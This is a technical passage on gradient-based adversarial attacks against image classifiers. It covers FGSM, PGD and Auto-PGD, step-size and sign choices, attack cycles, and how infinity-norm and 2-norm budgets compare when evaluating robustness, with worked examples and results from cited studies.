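Kurakin and colleagues extended FGSM into the basic iterative method, which takes many small sign steps, computing a new gradient before each one and clipping the image after it. They compared the two methods on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with the Inception v3 classifier. FGSM halved accuracy even at the smallest budgets they tested. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to a budget of 32 on the 0 to 255 scale and approached zero only near 128, where the noise also made the pictures unrecognisable to people. The basic iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at budgets below 48, but larger budgets did not make it more effective.

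Mądry and colleagues added a random start. The name "PGD" is loose, however, and Maini and colleagues use it for the basic iterative method too. With α for the step size, the full loop under an infinity-norm limit is:

1. Choose each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to the valid range.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + δ.
3. Add α · sign(g) to δ.
4. Clip each entry of δ to its budget, and each value of x + δ to the valid range.
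5. Return to line 2 until the planned number of steps is complete.

The table shows two iterations on four pixel values, on the 0 to 255 scale, with ε = 8 and α = 2. The gradient signs are invented, and the random start uses whole numbers to keep the arithmetic short.

| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 | Value 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image x | 120 | 252 | 60 | 200 |
| Random start δ | 7 | 2 | −3 | −7 |
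| Sign of gradient | + | + | − | + |
| δ after first step | 9 | 4 | −5 | −5 |
| δ after clipping | 8 | 3 | −5 | −5 |
| Sign of new gradient | + | + | + | + |
| δ after second step | 10 | 5 | −3 | −3 |
| δ after clipping | 8 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The attacked image is now (128, 255, 57, 197). The first value stopped at the budget and the second at the top of the valid range. The third went down and came back because its gradient changed sign.

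### Why one step falls short

FGSM relies on the gradient at the original image, but the gradient can change as the image does. Suppose an image has two pixel values, and let a and b be their changes as fractions of the budget, so that each lies between −1 and 1. Let the loss rise by

4a + b − 3ab.

Let a and b be the changes to the two values, as fractions of the budget. The gradient of the loss is (4 − 3b, 1 − 3a). At the original image it is (4, 1), so FGSM raises both values by the full budget. The linearised loss gives a gain of 5, but the actual gain is 2, because raising the second value lowers the loss once the first has risen by more than a third of the budget. The best allowed point is a = 1, b = −1, with a gain of 6. PGD, starting from the original image with steps of a quarter of the budget, raises both values for two steps, then starts lowering the second, and reaches the best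 point after eight steps.

Mądry and colleagues also saw signs in real networks that the linear approximation can fail. Some of their adversarial perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image, so the loss would have fallen if it were linear. The perturbations matched that gradient less closely as the budget grew. When the budget was small, the loss was often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD.

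Their adversarially trained MNIST network, from 2017, shows how much the number of steps and random starts can matter. The budget was 0.3 on the 0 to 1 scale:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |

The error rate was 4.4% under FGSM and 10.7% under the strongest version of PGD, so a test with FGSM alone would have missed more than half of the errors. The CIFAR-10 network described earlier was also about ten points less accurate under 20-step PGD than under FGSM.

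In adversarial training, a single step also explores too little of the allowed set, so models can overfit to FGSM. The remedies that You and Lee list for this "catastrophic overfitting" include random starts, stronger noise and varying step sizes, all of which expose the model to more of that set.

### Step size and reach

A pixel value can move at most the step size times the number of steps. Kurakin and colleagues moved pixel values one level at a time and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is 20 steps for a limit ε of 16 and 36 for a limit of 32. They chose this rule by judgement, to reach the limit without making the experiments too slow.

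A random start can double the distance a pixel value has to move, because a value that begins at −ε may have to reach +ε. The shorter attacks that Mądry and colleagues used could move a value only 14 of the 16 units across this interval on CIFAR-10, and 0.4 of the 0.6 on MNIST. Their longer attacks could move it up to 40 on CIFAR-10 and 1 on MNIST, which may be one reason those attacks did better.

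PGD can be weaker than FGSM when its steps add up to too little distance. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of cybersecurity classifiers for tabular data, at first found PGD to be the weaker attack. It then tested five step sizes from 0.005 to 0.10, with ten steps each. PGD became stronger as the step size increased, and it beat FGSM at 0.05 and above. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.1, a third of the way to a limit of 0.3.

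Mądry and colleagues said they used sign steps because these make the step size easier to choose. A sign step of 2 moves every value with a non-zero gradient by 2, however large or small the gradient is. The size of a raw gradient step depends on the scale of the gradient, which differs between models and can change during an attack. When Yang, Chen and colleagues later tuned both kinds of attack, they searched step sizes from 0.2ε to 2ε for sign steps, but from 1 to more than 30,000 for raw gradients.

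Dividing the gradient by its 2-norm also fixes the length of the step, so this convenience isn't unique to the sign. For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Maini and colleagues set the step to a tenth of the budget under both norms, using a step of 0.003 and a budget of 0.03 for the infinity norm, and a step of 0.05 and a budget of 0.5 for the 2-norm.

### Auto-PGD

With a large fixed step size, the attack explores the allowed set quickly but overshoots peaks in the loss, while with a small one it climbs more precisely but may stay near a poor starting point. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced Auto-PGD, which starts with large steps and shrinks them when progress slows, so the user chooses only the number of steps.

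Auto-PGD begins with a step size of 2ε. Under the infinity norm, the first step therefore moves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient to one end of its allowed interval, wherever it started. Later steps include momentum by combining 75% of the newly computed move with 25% of the previous one and projecting the result.

At set checkpoints, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

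- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the image with the highest loss so far. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch gives the attack time to explore, and the later checkpoints let it settle quickly. A longer run explores for longer, so the loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

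Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models trained to resist infinity-norm attacks. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. With cross-entropy as the loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average robust accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the best single setting of ordinary PGD, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. Auto-PGD is only slightly stronger than well-tuned PGD on average, but it doesn't need tuning for each model. In the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, Auto-PGD was consistently among the leading infinity-norm attacks, though no attack found the smallest known perturbation in every case.

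No step size helps if the computed gradient is zero. With cross-entropy loss, this can happen when a model assigns almost all of the probability to the true class, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model for which nearly every gradient entry was zero, so PGD barely worked. Dividing the model's class scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the predicted labels, and the attack then gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness. For such cases, they proposed a loss based on ratios of differences between class scores, which rescaling does not affect.

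### Does the sign throw away useful information?

The main objection to sign steps is that they ignore the size of each gradient entry. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues wrote in *WITCHcraft* (2019) that the advantage of signed over raw gradients had puzzled the field since its discovery. *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* (2021) argues that taking the sign makes the step point in a different direction from the gradient. In the four-value example, a step along the gradient would gain about 19% more than a sign step of the same straight-line length.

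But that comparison uses the 2-norm. Under an infinity-norm limit, the larger changes in such a step would exceed the limit, and the sign step is the best one for a linear loss. When the loss is curved, the size of a gradient entry is useful because a small entry is more likely to change sign soon. In the example of the two pixel values, the second had the smaller gradient, and its first two steps went the wrong way. Steps proportional to the gradient would have moved it less.

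Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested whether raw gradients could work better than sign steps. Simply removing the sign from PGD made the attack weaker in most cases. On one CIFAR-10 model with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy after seven steps was 43.2% with sign steps and 44.5% with raw gradients. Sign steps pushed 87% of pixel values to the limit, compared with 59% for raw gradients, which left many values almost unchanged.

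Yang and colleagues blamed clipping as well as the small size of many raw steps. If one value has gone far past the limit and another only just past it, clipping sets both to ε and erases the difference. Their alternative, raw gradient descent (RGD), keeps an unclipped perturbation in memory. At each step it computes the gradient at the clipped image but adds it to the unclipped perturbation, so a value far beyond the limit needs a long run of opposing gradients to move back inside. RGD clips the stored perturbation only after the last step.

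On the same model, RGD reduced robust accuracy to 42.9%, slightly below ordinary PGD. It beat PGD in 17 of 19 combinations of model and budget and tied in the other two. The largest improvement was 1.15 percentage points, and the average was about a third of a point. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on vision systems, describes RGD as consistently better than PGD, which fits these results but omits how small most of the gains were. The comparison also used only seven steps. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, reply that attacks without the sign have often performed about as well as sign-based ones when both have enough steps.

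*Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods* reports larger gains, averaging 11.3% against normally trained models, but these are for transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the image on one model and uses it against another whose gradient is unavailable. Such an attack can improve without raising the loss further on the first model, so the result doesn't show that the sign is a poor choice in the white-box setting.

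A compromise between the sign and the raw gradient is also possible. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that taking the sign is the same as dividing each gradient entry by its own absolute value. It proposes dividing instead by a measure built up from earlier gradients, as the training method AdaGrad does. An entry that is unusually small compared with its past values then produces a smaller step.

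### Does projection undo progress?

Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2022) object to projection itself in *Constrained Gradient Descent*. The loss in PGD does not depend on the limit, so its gradient may keep pointing outside the allowed set while a successful image lies in another direction inside it. Projection then removes part of each step, which may work against the attacker.

Under the infinity norm, clipping can shorten or cancel a pixel value's move but can't reverse it, provided the value starts inside its interval. A clipped sign step therefore never lowers the linearised loss, although the actual loss can fall if it is strongly curved. The more serious problem is probably wasted steps, when many values are held at their limits and the rest move back and forth.

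Constrained gradient descent (CGD) lets the image leave the allowed set during the attack and adds a penalty for doing so. The penalty is the sum, over all pixel values, of the squared distance beyond the limit. CGD gradually increases the weight of this penalty to bring the image back within the limit, and it clips only the copies it checks for success. It also uses the size of the gradient, through the common training method Adam.

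Lin and colleagues mainly studied targeted attacks, and they also introduced a new loss that pushes down every class scoring above the target. This loss accounts for much of the improvement. Adding it to Auto-PGD produced 0.5% to 12.3% more adversarial examples on average, depending on the dataset and model. Switching from Auto-PGD to CGD with the same loss added only another 0.3% to 1.3%. That gain was statistically significant in 11 of 16 tests, and CGD took 11% to 19% less time.

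The comparison somewhat favoured CGD, because Lin and colleagues tuned its settings for each defence while Auto-PGD ran with its standard ones. Each attack also found adversarial examples that the other missed. In one set of 10,000 attempts, CGD found on average 199 that Auto-PGD with the new loss missed, and Auto-PGD found 165 that CGD missed. Using both attacks would therefore give a better estimate of robustness than using only the more successful one.

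### Walking in circles

Sign steps of a fixed size can keep moving back and forth around a peak instead of settling on it, which engineers call chattering. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) gives the standard steepest-descent step under the infinity norm as sign(g) multiplied by ‖g‖₁, which shrinks with the gradient near a smooth peak. PGD leaves out this factor, so its steps stay the same size however close the peak is. *Low-Bit Distributed Constrained Optimization with Application to Optimal Scheduling and Allocation* (2026), which studies sign steps outside adversarial attacks, proves that reducing the step size can make the remaining error as small as desired.

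With clipping, the attack can enter an exact cycle. Suppose PGD starts from the original image with a step of ε/4, and no pixel would leave the valid range. Each entry of δ can then take only nine values, from −ε to ε in steps of ε/4. If the attack returns to an earlier perturbation, it computes the same gradient and repeats the same steps forever. In the worked PGD example, this would happen if the first, second and fourth values stayed at their limits while the third kept alternating between −5 and −3.

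Doldo and colleagues found that such cycles are common when a model resists the attack. In many of them, the image alternates between two points on the boundary of the allowed set. Cycles of four or more steps were much more common on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet. The researchers saw no cycles in the interior of the set.

One improvement is to store a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stop as soon as one recurs. Every image in the cycle has already failed to fool the model, so further steps can't succeed. Stopping early therefore gives the same robust accuracy as the full run. This requires each step to depend only on the current image, which rules out attacks with momentum or changing step sizes.

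The tests covered 12 robust models, with up to 1,000 steps per image and a step of ε/4. On one ImageNet model, early stopping cut the total from 29.1 million steps to 2.7 million and left robust accuracy unchanged at 58.15%. The savings were about 90% or more on four of the five ImageNet models and 42% on the fifth. They were above 95% on four of the seven CIFAR models, 46% on one and below 2% on two. On those last two models, most of the images that resisted the attack never entered a detectable cycle within 1,000 steps.

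Most of the saved steps come from images that resist the attack. When PGD fools a model, it usually does so quickly, with a median of two or three steps on these models, and the baseline runs already stopped once the model was fooled. An attacker can use the saved steps for new random starts. Doldo and colleagues tried this on the seven CIFAR models, but it lowered robust accuracy by no more than 0.34 percentage points.

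They also compared PGD with Auto-PGD on the same seven models, using cross-entropy for both. Fixed-step PGD with early stopping gave the lower robust accuracy on five of them, in four cases by 7 to 11 points. These gaps are hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's earlier comparison, where Auto-PGD was slightly ahead on average, so the difference may come from how the attacks were set up. The results still support using fixed-step PGD as a first test that takes little compute and saving other attacks for the images on which it fails.

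Random step sizes are another way to avoid cycles. In WITCHcraft, Chiang and colleagues keep the sign but choose a new random step size, between zero and twice the usual size, for every pixel value at every step. On the CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, this lowered robust accuracy from 47.04% to 45.92% with 20 steps, but only from 45.29% to 45.20% with 100. On the MNIST network, it still lowered robust accuracy by about 0.9 points with 500 steps.

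## How much change each norm allows at its usual budget

Any comparison between the two attacks depends on their budgets. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets are 8/255 for the infinity norm and 0.5 for the 2-norm. The 2-norm budget is tighter for most purposes, even though its number is about 16 times as large.

### The inequality between the norms

For a perturbation δ of an image with d pixel values,

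‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The sum of the squared changes includes the square of the largest change, so it is at least that square. Each of the d squares is at most the largest, so the sum is at most d times the largest square. Taking square roots shows that the 2-norm is at least the infinity norm and at most √d times the infinity norm.

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one pixel value changes. If that change is 0.03, the infinity norm and the 2-norm are both 0.03. The right inequality becomes an equality when every value changes by the same amount, up or down. FGSM produces this kind of perturbation whenever no gradient entry is zero and no pixel value has to be clipped to the valid range.

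An infinity-norm limit of ε therefore allows every perturbation with a 2-norm up to ε, and none with a 2-norm above √d · ε, where d is the number of pixel values. With two pixel values, these two 2-norms differ by a factor of 1.41, so the disc and the square look similar when drawn. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the factor is √3,072 ≈ 55.4.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use the upper end of this range to convert budgets. They argue that the 2-norm budget should be √d times the infinity-norm budget to keep a typical pixel change the same size, but the usual budgets do not follow this rule.

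### The usual budgets on CIFAR-10

If every value in a CIFAR-10 image changes by 8/255, the 2-norm of the perturbation is 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74. That is about three and a half times the usual 2-norm budget of 0.5.

What 0.5 allows depends on how the attacker spends it:

| Use of a 2-norm budget of 0.5 | Change per value, in levels out of 255 |
|---|---|
| Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | 2.3 |
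| Spread evenly over 254 values | 8 |
| Spent on one value | 127 |

The middle row comes from dividing the budget in levels, 127.5, by 8 and squaring the result. An attacker under the 2-norm limit can therefore change only about 8% of the values by the full 8 levels, and must then leave the rest unchanged.

Neither allowed set contains the other. Raising every value by 8 levels is within the infinity-norm limit but far outside the 2-norm limit, while raising one value by 100 levels is within the 2-norm limit but far outside the infinity-norm limit. A model that resists every perturbation in one set may therefore still fail on some in the other. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, construct a two-class problem in which a classifier whose boundary lies midway between the classes in the infinity norm has 2-norm adversarial examples at a distance that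 shrinks in proportion to 1/√d as the dimension d grows.

Both budgets are conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* argues that the larger one, 8/255, is unrealistically strong on CIFAR-10 because even simple detectors recognise the attacked images almost perfectly.

Measurements of real attacks fit the arithmetic. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, ran PGD on CIFAR-10 with budgets of about 0.03 for the infinity norm and 0.8 for the 2-norm. On a model without any defence, the average perturbations had these sizes:

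| Attack | Average 2-norm | Average infinity norm |
|---|---|---|
| PGD under the infinity norm | 1.400 | 0.031 |
| PGD under the 2-norm | 0.830 | 0.075 |

With an infinity norm of 0.031, the largest possible 2-norm is 1.72. The infinity-norm attack reached 81% of that, so most values must have been at or near their limit. The 2-norm attack spread its changes less evenly. A 2-norm of 0.830 spread equally would change each value by 0.015, but the largest change averaged five times that. Each attack typically ended outside the other's allowed set.

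### Comparing volumes

Araujo and colleagues chose their two budgets to give allowed sets of equal volume, ignoring the valid range, as a way of comparing attacks of similar strength. The infinity-norm set is a cube with sides of 2ε, so its volume is (2ε)ᵈ. The radius of a 2-norm ball with the same volume is

r = (2ε/√π) · Γ(d/2 + 1)^(1/d),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For large d this is close to 0.484 · √d · ε. With ε = 8/255 and d = 3,072, the radius is about 0.84, well above the usual 0.5.

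Sets of equal volume still have almost nothing in common in high dimensions. A random point in the cube has a squared 2-norm close to dε²/3, whereas the ball of equal volume stops at about 0.234 · dε². With thousands of values, the random variation around the average is far too small to close that gap. Araujo and colleagues prove that the shared fraction of the volume falls to zero as d grows. Their formula puts it at no more than about 10⁻¹³ for CIFAR-10. (Their table prints 10⁻⁵⁷⁸, which does not follow from the formula, but either number is negligible.)

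Volume is a poor measure of an attack's strength. Raising the infinity-norm limit from 8 levels to 8.01 multiplies the cube's volume by about 46 but the linear gain by only 1.00125. Similarly, the 8-level cube's volume is larger than that of the ball of radius 0.5 by a factor with nearly 700 digits, although the ball's radius is only 41% less than that of a ball with the same volume as the cube.

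The strength of the attack depends on how far the allowed set extends in the directions that raise the loss. The set's volume describes where a random point would fall, but an attacker does not choose points at random. Araujo and colleagues note that PGD perturbations usually use the whole budget and so lie in a very small part of the set.

### Comparing gains

The gain formulas from the previous section measure this reach for a linear loss. An infinity-norm attack gains ε∞‖g‖₁ and a 2-norm attack gains ε₂‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient. The infinity-norm attack gains more when

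‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ > ε₂/ε∞.

For the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, the right-hand side is 0.5/(8/255) ≈ 15.9. The left-hand side measures how widely the gradient is spread across its entries, from 1 if only one entry is non-zero to √d if all entries have the same size. Its square can be read as an effective number of entries. For the earlier gradient (3, −4, 0, 12), the square is (19/13)² ≈ 2.1, so this gradient is about as concentrated as one with two non-zero entries of equal size.

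Suppose the gradient entries are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The average absolute entry is then √(2/π) · σ ≈ 0.80σ, which gives:

- infinity norm: 8/255 × 0.80σ × 3,072 ≈ 77σ
- 2-norm: 0.5 × σ × √3,072 ≈ 28σ

The infinity-norm attack gains about 2.8 times as much. To match it, the 2-norm budget would have to rise from 0.5 to about 1.39. Even the equal-volume budget of 0.84 falls short, as the infinity-norm attack still gains 1.65 times as much. (For large d, this ratio approaches √e, whatever the value of ε.)

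The result reverses for a concentrated gradient. If k entries have the same size and all the others are zero, ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is √k, so the 2-norm attack gains more when k is below about 254, the same number as in the table of budgets. Below that number, the 2-norm attack can change each of the k values by more than 8 levels. The infinity-norm attack can change each by at most 8, and its changes to the other values do not affect the loss.

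Real image gradients seem to be much closer to the spread-out case. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many CIFAR-10 networks with different defences and found that the average 1-norm and 2-norm of the gradient were almost exactly proportional across them. Independent entries of equal variance would produce this pattern, but the pattern does not prove that the entries are normally distributed. Araujo and colleagues measured an average largest change of 0.075 under the 2-norm. A single step along a normally distributed gradient would give about 0.055, so the real perturbations were somewhat more concentrated.

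Training a model on infinity-norm attacks can concentrate 2-norm perturbations further. Against such a model, the largest change in Araujo and colleagues' 2-norm attack rose from 0.075 to 0.200, with the same total 2-norm. This is consistent with Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' finding that training on small infinity-norm attacks is approximately the same as penalising the 1-norm of the gradient, since such penalties tend to favour a few large entries over many small ones. But a change of 0.200 uses only about 6% of the squared budget, so most of the perturbation may still have been widely spread.

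The factor of 2.8 depends on the shape of the gradient and on the loss being linear over the whole allowed set, which is a less safe assumption for a perturbation of length 1.74 than for one of length 0.5. The calculation also ignores the valid range of pixel values and applies both attacks to the same model, whereas public rankings usually test different models under each norm. The factor applies to the loss, not the error rate. If a perturbation of length 0.5 is already enough to misclassify an image, a stronger attack on that image doesn't raise the error rate, so how often each attack succeeds has to be measured.

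### Does a per-pixel limit get looser as images grow?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a fixed infinity-norm limit becomes more dangerous as the number of pixel values grows. Take a linear model whose output is a weighted sum of n pixel values, and let m be the average absolute weight. The best perturbation changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight, so the output moves by

ε · m · n.

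The largest change to any pixel value stays at ε however many values the image has, but the effects of these changes on the output add up. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the output moves by 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 image and by 47 on a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 49 times as many values.

The argument depends on three assumptions: the model is close to linear over the range of the attack, the average weight stays the same as the image grows, and the change in output needed to flip the label does not grow as fast as the image. Goodfellow and colleagues defended the first by pointing out that developers deliberately build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The main objections are to the other two.

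Simon-Gabriel and colleagues dispute the constant weights. Developers usually start training with weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so that signals keep a similar strength from layer to layer. The average weight then shrinks as 1/√n, and the total effect grows as √n instead of n. They prove this for a broad class of networks before training. In the same networks, the 2-norm of the gradient of each class score does not depend on the size of the image, so a fixed 2-norm budget gains nothing from the extra pixels. The table shows how much the linear effect grows between 3,072 and 150,528 pixel values:

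| Fixed budget | If the average weight stays the same | If it shrinks as 1/√n |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity norm | 49 times | 7 times |
| 2-norm | 7 times | no growth |

To test whether this holds after training, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, and trained similar networks at each size. After ordinary training, the 1-norm of the gradient grew in proportion to √d, and networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable to infinity-norm PGD, though equally accurate on unaltered images. Stronger adversarial training weakened the dependence on image size and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy was starting to fall.

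In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) object to the third premise. They point out that if the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, the output for the original image also grows in proportion to n, so the perturbation has the same relative effect at every size. They tested this by training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, first at 28 × 28 pixels and then enlarged to 200 × 200. Causing 99% of the test digits to be misclassified required a perturbation with a 2-norm of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Spread evenly over the image, these are changes of 0.164 and 0.155 per pixel, so having fifty times as many pixels made the attack hardly any easier.

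They also give a linear problem with no adversarial examples. The images have 100 × 100 pixels, with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives every pixel in the right half equal weight, so an attacker can change the label only by turning that half grey, a change of about 0.5 in each of 5,000 pixel values. A person would notice this and no longer be sure of the class either.

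This refutes the strong version of the argument, that linearity and many pixels are enough by themselves. It is a weaker objection to the general claim, because the original output grows in proportion to n only when many pixels carry the same evidence, as in an enlarged digit. If the weighted pixel values mostly cancel, the original output grows more like √n, and the perturbation's effect grows faster than that.

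Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* that if a class's images are spread widely enough over the space of possible images, most of them must either be misclassified or have an adversarial example nearby, whatever the classifier. For a fixed 2-norm budget and a fixed limit on how tightly the class is concentrated, this guarantee does not depend on the number of pixels. They suggest letting the budget grow as √d, because the greatest possible distance between two images grows at that rate. For the infinity norm, the theorem gives the same guarantee as for a 2-norm budget of the same ε. At ε = 8/255, its lower bound on the probability is negative and therefore uninformative. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than dimension itself.

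*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) does find an effect of image size in real photographs. The researchers shrank high-resolution photographs to several sizes, keeping the content the same, and attacked a range of networks under the 2-norm. Larger images needed a smaller mean squared change to reach the same success rate. The change per value, if spread evenly, therefore fell with image size, whereas Tanay and Griffin had found it nearly constant. The images of each class also became more tightly concentrated at higher resolution, contrary to what theories like Shafahi and colleagues' assume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the networks.

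### Limiting how many values the attacker can change

An experiment can avoid some of these difficulties by holding the image and model fixed and varying only how many pixel values the attacker may change. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues did this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), with networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they chose k of the d pixel values at random, let PGD change only those, and recorded how often the model mislabeled the image at each budget. They also tried random combinations of pixel values in place of single ones.

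Plotted against the budget, each k gave a different success curve. The curves became nearly identical once Godfrey and colleagues rescaled the budget as follows:

- infinity norm: ε · k/d
- 2-norm: ε · √(k/d)

An attacker restricted to a quarter of the values needs four times the infinity-norm budget to succeed as often as before, but only twice the 2-norm budget. Under the 2-norm, the attacker can move the forbidden values' share of the budget to the permitted ones, which the infinity norm doesn't allow because it limits each value separately.

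The gain formulas predict both rules. A random quarter of the gradient entries has on average a quarter of the total absolute size, so ‖g‖₁ falls to a quarter. It also has on average a quarter of the total squared size, so ‖g‖₂ falls to about half. This simple calculation fits a large ImageNet network, which is good evidence that the linear approximation explains much of how PGD succeeds. In practice, success fell sharply only once the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the values.

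The experiment does not settle whether larger images are more vulnerable. The weights and the original output stay fixed as k changes, so it does not test the objections about how they grow with image size. The values were also chosen at random, and an attacker who picked those with the largest gradients would lose much less. According to the paper's appendix, the infinity-norm attack brought perturbations back within the limit by scaling down the whole perturbation instead of clipping each value, which probably made it weaker than standard PGD at every k.

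### The same budgets on larger images

Researchers sometimes carry a budget over from one image size to another. This keeps its meaning per pixel under the infinity norm but not under the 2-norm. For colour images of 32 × 32 and 224 × 224 pixels, the sums are:

| | d = 3,072 | d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-norm when every value changes by 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 2-norm of 0.5 spread evenly, in levels | 2.3 | 0.33 |
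| Share of values that 0.5 can change by 8 levels | 8.3% | 0.17% |
| Radius of a 2-norm ball as large as the 8/255 cube | 0.84 | 5.9 |
| Gain at 8/255 divided by gain at 0.5, normally distributed gradient | 2.8 | 19 |

The 2-norm budget would have to be 3.5 to allow the same evenly spread change of 2.3 levels on the larger image. With RobustBench's infinity-norm budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, the last ratio is still nearly 10. Shafahi and colleagues used a 2-norm budget of 10 for their ImageNet illustration, which comes to 6.6 levels per value. They note that larger budgets are typical for larger images.

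A uniform change of a third of a level is also too small to store in an ordinary image file, because rounding to whole levels returns every value to its original. An uneven perturbation can partly survive rounding. If the changes follow a normal distribution and have the same 2-norm of 0.5, about 13% exceed half a level and round to a full one. By the linear formula, the rounded perturbation keeps about three quarters of the gain, but its 2-norm rises to about 0.54, which is over the budget.

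Attacks that look for the smallest successful perturbation have this problem most often. *Walking on the Edge (2019)* notes that the distortions in recent work are so small that rounding changes them a lot. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding slightly weakened their attacks. When they needed to correct for this, they searched the neighbouring whole-level images by changing one pixel value at a time, which never failed.

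### A recent claim about the 2-norm

The difference in scale can lead researchers to the wrong explanation for a result. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025, revised 2026), Khan and Krawczyk study systems that use photographs to look for defects in manufactured products. They tested their defence with 20-step PGD under both norms, using budgets of 8/255 for the infinity norm and 64/255 for the 2-norm.

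The 2-norm attack lowered the defended system's detection score far less. The score is the probability that the system rates a random defective item as more suspicious than a random normal one. On MVTec-AD, a standard collection of such photographs, the system scored 97.7% without an attack, 93.6% under the 2-norm attack and 76.2% under the infinity-norm attack. Khan and Krawczyk call the 2-norm attacker "structurally weaker" at comparable nominal budgets, because the 2-norm spreads the change over all pixels rather than letting individual pixels reach a limit.

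The two budgets, however, allow very different amounts of change. The images have 448 × 448 pixels, or 602,112 pixel values. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a 2-norm of 24.3, which is 97 times the 2-norm budget of 0.25. That budget allows a change of a twelfth of a level to every value, or of 8 levels to only 64 values. For a normally distributed gradient, the infinity-norm attack has a linear gain about 77 times as large as the 2-norm attack's. Matching that gain would take a 2-norm budget of about 19.

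The explanation also reverses the effects of the two norms. Under the infinity norm, the attacker has an incentive to change every pixel, because leaving one unchanged does not allow larger changes to the others. Under the 2-norm, the attacker can concentrate the change, and this budget would allow a single value to change by 64 levels.

If the change in Khan and Krawczyk's 2-norm attack was spread evenly, the step rule may be the reason. Their general formula for PGD uses the sign of the gradient under every norm, which moves all values by the same amount. Under a 2-norm limit, such a step achieves about 80% of the best linear gain for a normally distributed gradient. That would weaken the attack a little, but the size of the budget matters far more. Khan and Krawczyk rightly warn that the high scores don't show special robustness to 2-norm attacks. A fairer test would use several larger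 2-norm budgets, up to at least 19.

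## How often attacks under each norm succeed

Measured success rates on CIFAR-10 mostly agree with the linear calculation, which predicted that the infinity-norm attack would succeed more often at the usual budgets. On MNIST, the infinity-norm attack succeeds less often against one kind of defended network, although PGD results mostly don't show this.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison uses the same model and the same images under both norms, runs each attack until more computation no longer raises its success rate, and states both budgets. Using the same images matters because many studies test only 1,000. At that sample size, a robust accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so results from two different samples can easily differ by two or three points by chance.

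The effort put into each attack is harder to equalise. Maini and colleagues found that using up to ten random restarts lowered robust accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The number of steps is a poor guide to effort, since Croce and Hein show that the loss under ordinary PGD usually levels off after a few steps. Even two implementations of the same attack can give different results. Maini and colleagues attacked one of their CIFAR-10 networks, which they had trained on 2-norm attacks, with an infinity-norm budget of 0.03. Their own PGD left 48.4% of images correctly classified, while the PGD in Foolbox, a library of attacks, left 28.5%. FGSM, the one-step version of PGD, left 43.4%. PGD should be at least as effective as FGSM, so the 48.4% figure is due more to a weak attack than to the network's robustness.

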